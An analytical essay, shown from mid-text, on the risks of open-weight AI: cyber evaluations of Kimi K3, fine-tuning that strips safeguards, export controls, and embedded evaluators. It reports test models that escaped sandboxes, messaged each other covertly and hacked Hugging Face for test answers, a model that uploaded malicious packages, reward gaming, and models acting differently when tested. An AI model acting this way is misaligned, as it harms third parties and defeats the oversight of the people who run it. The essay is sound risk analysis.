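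The harm from losing that control depends on what the model lets people do that they couldn't already and how well defenders have prepared by the time it is released.

### What ends when the weights are public

Suppose a criminal gang uses a closed model to break into company networks. The developer may notice the pattern in the gang's requests and ban its accounts. It can also update its filters to catch similar requests, or withdraw the model. If the gang runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer sees no requests and has no account to ban. An update reaches only the people who choose to install it, and taking down the download page leaves every existing copy working. For models with dangerous capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of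 misuse".

Many people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, which can watch for abuse and close accounts, so some oversight remains after the weights are released. Running Kimi K3 without a host, on three servers with 24 H100s in total, would cost $72 an hour at the rent of $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier. That would deter most hobbyists but not an organised gang. Smaller models can run on a laptop without a host.

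Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove this training. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so resistant designs can at best make the work more laborious. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards removed. A developer can release separate filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off. When UK AISI tested the hacking ability of recent open-weight models, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

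Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might give longer-lasting protection, because the model would never have learned it. In some experiments this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but Casper and colleagues also cite a test on gpt-oss in which it didn't work. Filtering the data may be less useful against hacking, since much of the knowledge needed to repair a security flaw would also help to exploit one.

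Some of the harm has already happened. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and no developer can withdraw them.

### Marginal risk

A mistaken release of weights can't be undone. To judge how harmful it would be, researchers use marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow.

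Suppose 1,000 people try to break into hospital networks in a year, and 20 succeed with the tools they have. If a new open-weight model raises that number to 26, its marginal risk is six more break-ins a year. If an equally capable open-weight model had come out a month earlier, the new one would add almost nothing, because all 26 would have succeeded without it.

This way of counting can hide a gradual increase. If five releases in a row each add six break-ins, the total rises from 20 to 50, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model made only a small difference. A government that judged each model only against the one before it might never find a reason to object.

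The choice of baseline also depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that before developers test a model, they should specify which attackers they are worried about, including those attackers' technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. For example, a gang with no one who can write exploits might gain a lot from Kimi K3, while an intelligence agency with its own frontier model would gain almost nothing.

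Attackers can misuse closed models too, which lowers the marginal risk of an open one. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers who had ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Someone who can do this reliably with the best closed model has little use for a weaker open one. But an attacker may need the model's help for many hours, and the provider of a closed model can close the account at any point. Some attackers may therefore prefer a weaker open-weight model that they can run without interruption.

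### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. The assessment covers two kinds of task.

ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon University test mentioned earlier, uses 41 Chrome vulnerabilities. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

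"The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before it | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | About 20 of 41 |
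| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 in 10 | – | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The 76% figure comes from The Decoder's report on the institutes' results. The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models is large, but it would be smaller in ordinary use because the institutes had switched off the closed models' external safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger closed model that refused the request.

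UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to do so. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the test simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through.

Ten attempts is also a very small sample, and one success is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 equally weak networks would have an 88% chance of breaching at least one. Failed attempts need not cost much. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

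A second set of tests supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but produced no verified solutions on the hardest set of challenges. Kimi K3 therefore added a moderate amount of risk compared with GLM-5.2, mostly to organisations with poor security, but it did not make the abilities of the best closed models publicly available.

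### How long do defenders have?

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in important software before anyone can download a model that would find the same ones.

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On a simulated network, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for October 2026, but it used different methods, so we can't tell from the two estimates whether the gap widened again in the autumn.

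If the delay is still four to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. It may take longer, as UK AISI warns that its results cannot predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April. However, OpenAI wrote in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the internal model behind its July security incident.

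A delay between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent helps defenders only if they can find a flaw, write a fix and install it in that time. Suppose a closed model with new hacking abilities appears on 1 January and an open-weight equivalent follows on 1 June. Security researchers take a month to find a serious flaw with the closed model, and the software's maker takes another month to fix it. A bank that installs the fix within two months is safe by 1 May. A hospital that takes eight months is exposed from June until the end of October.

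AI has sped up finding software flaws more than fixing them. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, describes schemes in which Anthropic and OpenAI give security firms and researchers access to their best hacking models to look for bugs in widely used software. In July the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, probably because of such tools. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A longer delay before releasing weights would do little to protect an organisation that never installs the fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where to look on machines that don't have it.

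Developers can give defenders more time by delaying the release of a model's weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model as a service, which gave defenders little time to find and fix vulnerabilities.

### Evidence from biology

Amodei's point about slow vaccines suggests that a delay of a few months is less useful in biology. The important question there is whether a model helps people do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

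*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. Among the 153 participants, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is some of the best evidence available on marginal risk, because the trial measured how people performed in hands-on work.

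The trial is much less informative about the models people can download now, because it used models from mid-2025. The best open-weight models of December 2026 trail the closed frontier by about four months on general measures, so they are closer to the closed models of summer 2026, which are a year newer than those in the trial. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

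The study's size also limits what it can detect. If one in twenty novices could complete the tasks without AI, and the two groups were of equal size, about three times as many would have to succeed with AI for the difference to be statistically significant. The study could easily miss a smaller but still worrying effect.

Written tests give more cause for concern. Zhang reports that in August 2025 gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss, which suggests that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. However, OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities.

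Such scores can mislead, since models that scored well did not turn novices in the trial into competent laboratory workers. But developers have become less confident that this will remain true. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anyone releasing the weights of a comparable model would have to be confident enough to make an irreversible decision.

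### Misuse and accidents with closed models

Keeping the weights private does not prevent serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government bodies. The group told the model that the work was defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding vulnerabilities, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its work.

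The campaign weakens the claim that closed models are safe, but it is also an example of successful monitoring. Anthropic detected it in September because the group was using Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims would have had to discover the campaign themselves, and they might not have realised that an AI was involved.

Closed developers have also caused intrusions by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but OpenAI found that they had got online through a flaw in the system that supplied software packages, and had used the same system as a message board to share discoveries. They broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and gained control of several of its computing clusters.

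OpenAI's monitoring did not prevent this. An internal team had seen some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not understand the extent of the problem. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later. It then locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

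Anthropic found four similar incidents. In each, a partner's faulty setup had connected a test to the real internet, although the model had been told it was in a simulation. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first treated these incidents mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the British institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

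All these models ran with reduced safeguards or none, as is common in tests of hacking ability. Closed developers can therefore be dangerous even when nobody else has the weights. But the incidents are also a warning about open release, because people can run an open-weight model without safeguards all the time. A capable open-weight model would let thousands of organisations repeat the same mistake, many of them with worse isolation than OpenAI's and no security team to notice. The developer could not withdraw every copy after an accident.

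### Defenders need models they can run

Hugging Face's response to the intrusion is the best case so far for giving defenders open weights. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents and wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This let the company finish in hours an analysis that would normally take days, and kept the stolen credentials in the log away from any outside provider.

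Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model ready before an attack, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Better filters or vetted accounts could solve part of the problem. OpenAI (2026) noted in an update to its first statement that by 28 July it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' hacking capabilities. This would not help a defender still waiting for approval when an attack began, or one in a country that had lost access to American models.

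GLM-5.2 was much less capable than the models that had carried out the attack, but it was good enough to read their logs. For finding new vulnerabilities, early access to closed models matters more.

### Can export controls help after publication?

Export controls work by requiring suppliers to withhold something, but once a model's weights are on the internet, anyone who has a copy can supply them. American policy has mostly recognised this. The Diffusion Rule's controls on weights applied only to closed models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, since restricting a model no better than a freely available one would achieve little. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

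Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, because limiting their supply slows the training of future models, though it does nothing about models already released.

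*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models to spread. Washington could order American hosts to drop a dangerous model, which would cut off the many customers who use it without handling the weights. Stopping someone from running a private copy would be much harder. Kimi K3 can fit on 24 H100s, about 3% of the threshold for the November rule on renting chips. A lower threshold might catch more attackers, but cloud companies would have to investigate a great many ordinary customers.

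Tech Policy Press published an argument for banning open-weight models that fail a government safety review. It compares the objection that a ban would not stop criminals, which Amodei has also raised, to the American slogan that outlawing guns leaves only outlaws with guns. The comparison has some merit, because removing a model from the main websites and hosting services would make it harder for unskilled attackers to use, and they may be the people it helps most. But one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody, whereas a gun ban makes the next gun harder to get. A ban on models would do far more good if it took effect before the weights were released, and an American ban could not prevent a release in Beijing.

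Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may reduce visibility more than it reduces risk, because users will move to places where nobody can watch them. His evidence is indirect, since none of it measures what attackers do when a model becomes harder to get. He cites an American prosecution over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, which shows that people will break the law to get computing power. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools, but this is about employees ignoring company rules, often to use public services whose providers can see everything they type.

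In June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order against Anthropic and promoted it as a model without borders, according to Lawfare. Although this looks like displacement, the timing shows good marketing more than a response to restriction, because the company must have trained the model well before the order.

Gomes's argument is most convincing for hosted models. If the United States banned them, a start-up that used one through an American cloud company might switch to a foreign host, where American investigators would see less. The argument is weak for private copies, because nobody can see how people use those now. The attackers who most want to avoid attention probably run their own copies already, so investigators would lose little information about them under a restriction, which would also do little to stop them.

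## Does decentralisation make AI safety evaluation better or worse?

Publishing a model's weights lets many more people test it. But the weights don't show how the developer trained the model, which other models the company uses internally or what people do with their copies. Outsiders usually learn about these things only if the developer gives them access. Most outside testers also can't examine an open model properly until it is released, and by then the developer can no longer withdraw it.

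### What each kind of access reveals

The simplest evaluation is a capability test, in which evaluators give a model tasks and see which ones it completes. They can do this through an API. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

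People who test a model through its public service can't be sure that the provider isn't limiting its abilities. Fable 5 launched with a hidden filter that weakened its help with frontier AI research. Anyone who tested that ability through the service would have underestimated the model without realising it.

Someone who downloads the weights knows exactly which model they have and can also study its internal workings. This access has exposed a weakness in "unlearning", which is extra training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research that defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by altering particular patterns in their internal activity. The training had hidden the knowledge without removing it, which an evaluator who could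 only question the model might have missed.

Open weights also let researchers check each other's results. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack them, even the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The comparison is rough because one step can use several examples. However, only fully open projects such as Marin let others repeat the original training.

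To learn how training changed a model, evaluators need versions saved along the way, which developers rarely publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports from joint work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders said they wanted. Someone with only the finished model could have found this preference, but not that it had grown during training.

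Companies also hold most of the evidence about real-world use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much Anthropic's use of AI is speeding up its own research. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a broad index of capabilities (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR used internal data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use that no outsider could have gathered from a downloaded model.

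| What an evaluator wants to know | Public service | Downloaded weights | Access inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Yes, if the provider runs it at full strength | Yes, including after fine-tuning | Yes, including unreleased models |
| How it works internally | Very little | Yes | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Whether others get the same result | Only while the provider leaves the model unchanged | Yes | Rarely, because much of the evidence is confidential |
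| How training changed it | No | Little, without the data and earlier versions | Yes, if the developer shares its records |
| How people use it | No | No, apart from download counts and public copies | The developer's own use, and some of its customers' |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses some of the worst dangers. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Testing the model also can't reveal whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it, and the danger may depend on that. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

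The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this argument, because it was carried out mainly by an unreleased OpenAI prototype that outsiders could neither test nor download. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, a few months before the break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator would need this kind of access to find such a problem in advance.

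### Testing before an open release

Tests before an open release have to catch many of the problems that monitoring would catch after a closed model's launch. Tse and colleagues tried to adapt safety evaluation to this in a framework published in November 2026, a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the open-weight developer Z.AI. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, which has an obvious interest in keeping open releases acceptable, but several of the recommendations would make such releases harder.

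Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They also consider how well society could withstand the harm. A model that is good at hacking might be acceptable if hospitals installed security fixes within days, but not if they took eight months.

Suppose a developer scores dangerous capability from 0 to 100. It might offer models scoring up to 60 through its own service, relying on filters and account bans to stop most misuse, but publish a model's weights only if it scored below 40. The framework doesn't set the size of this gap, so two developers could follow it in good faith and make opposite decisions about the same model.

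There is good reason for some margin. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove it safe. A danger the tests miss is much harder to deal with in an open-weight model.

Developers must also consider how others could modify the model after release. Many users can't remove safeguards themselves, but a skilled team can do it once and publish the modified model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own model before release, by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks or editing its weights, and to judge the release by the most dangerous version they can make. They also want outside auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity.

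OpenAI did some of this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside experts reviewed the methods and results, and that OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. The experts didn't repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major developers have the necessary infrastructure and skills. Although removing a model's refusals can be cheap, finding out how dangerous it could become with expert training is expensive, and few outsiders can do that before a release, when the result could still change the decision to release it.

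The framework's advice on how much testing to do is less convincing. It would require the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for models well below the frontier. This saves effort on models that add little risk. But if open-weight models stay well behind an advancing frontier, each new one could qualify for light measures, however capable it was. Judging each release by its marginal risk has the same weakness. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether small increases in risk have added up.

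Z.AI followed some of its own advice when releasing GLM-5.3. According to the framework, vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

Tse and colleagues do not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, in their list of risks that open release makes worse. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release worsens this risk compared with closed release, and promise to add it if such evidence appears.

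The public record partly supports them. The models that broke into outside systems during their developers' tests in 2026 belonged to closed developers. Apollo Research also expects some of the most severe loss-of-control risks to arise inside companies before release, so publishing the weights afterwards would not be the cause.

But evidence is scarce partly because hardly anyone can collect it. Suppose open and closed models each caused 20 incidents in a year. If developers of closed models detected and disclosed 15 of theirs, while the many separate users of open models reported only three, closed models would look five times as dangerous. The framework itself acknowledges that developers cannot observe how people use an open-weight model.

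Other parts of the framework also suggest that open release could make loss of control worse. Tse and colleagues warn that harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in a popular base model, such as the ability to game monitoring after release, can spread to many products. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot repair every copy or lock the model away as OpenAI did with its prototype after the break-in.

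Under the framework, developers should also suspend a release if the model crosses a red line for loss of control, so the omission doesn't mean that Z.AI would ignore the danger. The claim fairly describes what researchers have shown so far, but it's a weak reason to leave loss of control out of the risks that developers assess before an irreversible decision.

### What evaluators still cannot do

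Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models. Their survey appeared in a journal in March 2026 and mostly describes practice in 2025. At that time, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to make it dangerous by fine-tuning it before release. Reports on most other models didn't cover tampering.

Even a willing developer would not know which attacks to try. Most research has tested fine-tuning, but merging a model with another, removing parts of it or compressing it can also weaken its safeguards. The result of fine-tuning depends on the data, the number of steps and how strongly each step changes the weights. Testing every combination would be impractical, and researchers don't yet know which few would represent the rest. A safeguard may pass a test because the testers didn't try an attack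 that would have defeated it.

Removing dangerous material from the training data leaves a similar gap. Researchers made a model that knew little about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Evaluators should therefore test such a model both with and without a search tool. Casper and colleagues knew of no test showing whether a large model without specialist knowledge would be worse at finding and using the right documents.

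After a model's weights are released, the number of modified versions makes safety evaluation harder. Testing each of the 150,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face with one full-length hacking attempt would cost about $6.9 million, at the $46 per attempt that UK AISI estimated for GLM-5.2. Many derivatives are small and would cost less to test. Most don't need testing, but evaluators need a way to find the few that do.

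Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was built from, or plant a hidden mark that identifies later copies. These methods could show that a dangerous model was derived from Qwen, for example, but not who was running it, and a determined user can often defeat them.

### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Late in 2026 two closed developers started letting evaluators work inside their companies. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access, and compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise.

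Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

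METR's November report on Anthropic's research shows how much the power to redact matters. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and list what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

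The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full version. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic had more formal power under an earlier arrangement, which allowed it to block METR's review of part of its August risk report altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. When reviewers get deeper access, the public can receive a better-informed conclusion but see less of the evidence for it.

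OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of what OpenAI said about these organisations' work.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
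| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

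The terms are better than OpenAI's usual terms a year earlier, which let it review and approve evaluators' publications. Apollo Research says OpenAI may now ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

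Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly describes the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will send its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, if Transluce had found a problem in the prototype that later broke into Hugging Face, it could have warned the committee but not the public.

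Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people most worried about a problem from coming forward. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more people.

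### Who chooses the inspectors?

Both programmes leave the main choices to the developer. Asawa and Gonzalez raised this objection to outside evaluations in June, before either programme began. In September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

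In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

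The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic could end METR's access or choose another evaluator next year, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator after a critical report. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR stated prominently in its November report that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, which is some sign that METR has resisted this pressure. METR also took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But one report cannot show how METR would behave if it found something that threatened a major product launch.

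When a finished model has open weights, as Kimi K3 does, critics can download it and publish unfavourable results without anyone's permission. Independent evaluation of training and internal use would still require someone other than the developer to appoint the evaluators and guarantee their access.

### Would there be enough evaluators?

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and mainly answered one question. If every frontier developer had a permanent team of six evaluators, five developers would need 30 evaluators and thirty would need 180. The same few organisations are already in demand. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

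Open-weight developers may add less to this workload. Any qualified group with suitable hardware can test the finished model, and others can reuse the results because everyone has the same weights. Universities, companies and governments could divide the work without negotiating a contract for each model. But they would still need access from the developer to learn about training or stronger models it had not released.

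Having more developers also lets evaluators compare results across companies and find differences they could not see with only one developer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of how much progress had accelerated fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

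Competition can also improve standards of access, since OpenAI made its promise within days of Anthropic making one. But OpenAI then offered much less than its chief executive had promised. Developers who choose their own evaluators could also compete by picking lenient ones.

A common standard would help readers compare the access evaluators get at different companies, even if no law required the companies to meet it. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators to have a published policy for handling the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI.

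### Which developers fall outside the law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that passed the compute threshold would still have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Developers above the revenue threshold must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

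New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same $500 million revenue threshold. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers above it will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

The largest American companies easily exceed these limits, while the projects that supporters of decentralisation most want to encourage fall well below them. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run uses about 2.7% of California's compute threshold, and Covenant-72B used about 0.5%. Exempting these projects is reasonable at their present capability, because a small research group could spend much of its budget on compliance. But a fixed threshold will exempt increasingly dangerous models as algorithms improve.

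Kimi K3 may be a more important gap in California's law. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If Moonshot used fewer tokens, the law would not cover the model, however capable it was. Kimi K3 would reach the European Union's lower threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, at about 16 trillion tokens.

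Tse and colleagues note that European law requires even providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks by modifying it can become legally responsible as its provider.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not exempt foreign companies. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so both laws could cover it if it trained a large enough model. Smaller Chinese developers may not earn enough to face the heavier duties. Either law would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the United States. An American cloud company that only hosts Kimi K3 has not trained it, so California does not treat the host as the model's developer.

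## What lies between a few closed developers and unrestricted release?

Asawa and Gonzalez think that a society has already failed if it must choose between unrestricted open weights and trusting a few private companies. Several proposals try to avoid that choice. Some would change the terms on which people can use a frontier model, while others would create public institutions to study or build models. States could also promise each other access, or pool their computers.

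### Access that narrows as capability rises

A government could let anyone have a weak model but make the users of stronger ones identify themselves. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

- **Tier 1, for learning,** contains deliberately limited models that anyone can download anonymously.
- **Tier 2, for exploration,** serves researchers and businesses. Users of its more capable models may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
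- **Tier 3, for frontier AI,** is open only to vetted organisations, which use the models through a recorded service. Nobody publishes the weights.

An independent body would judge each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicated. A company couldn't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. A moderately capable model might move towards Tier 3 if it could work unsupervised for long periods or create other agents.

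Developers would keep the power to build, change and stop their models, but the independent body would decide who else could use them. Anthropic already makes this kind of decision itself, giving Mythos 5 to chosen partners and Fable 5 to everyone else. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to take over such decisions, with an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical rules. That model doesn't fit very well, because the task force's standards are voluntary and it has never decided who may go online. A body that decided who could use AI models would need legal force, and companies and governments would have good reason to try to capture it.

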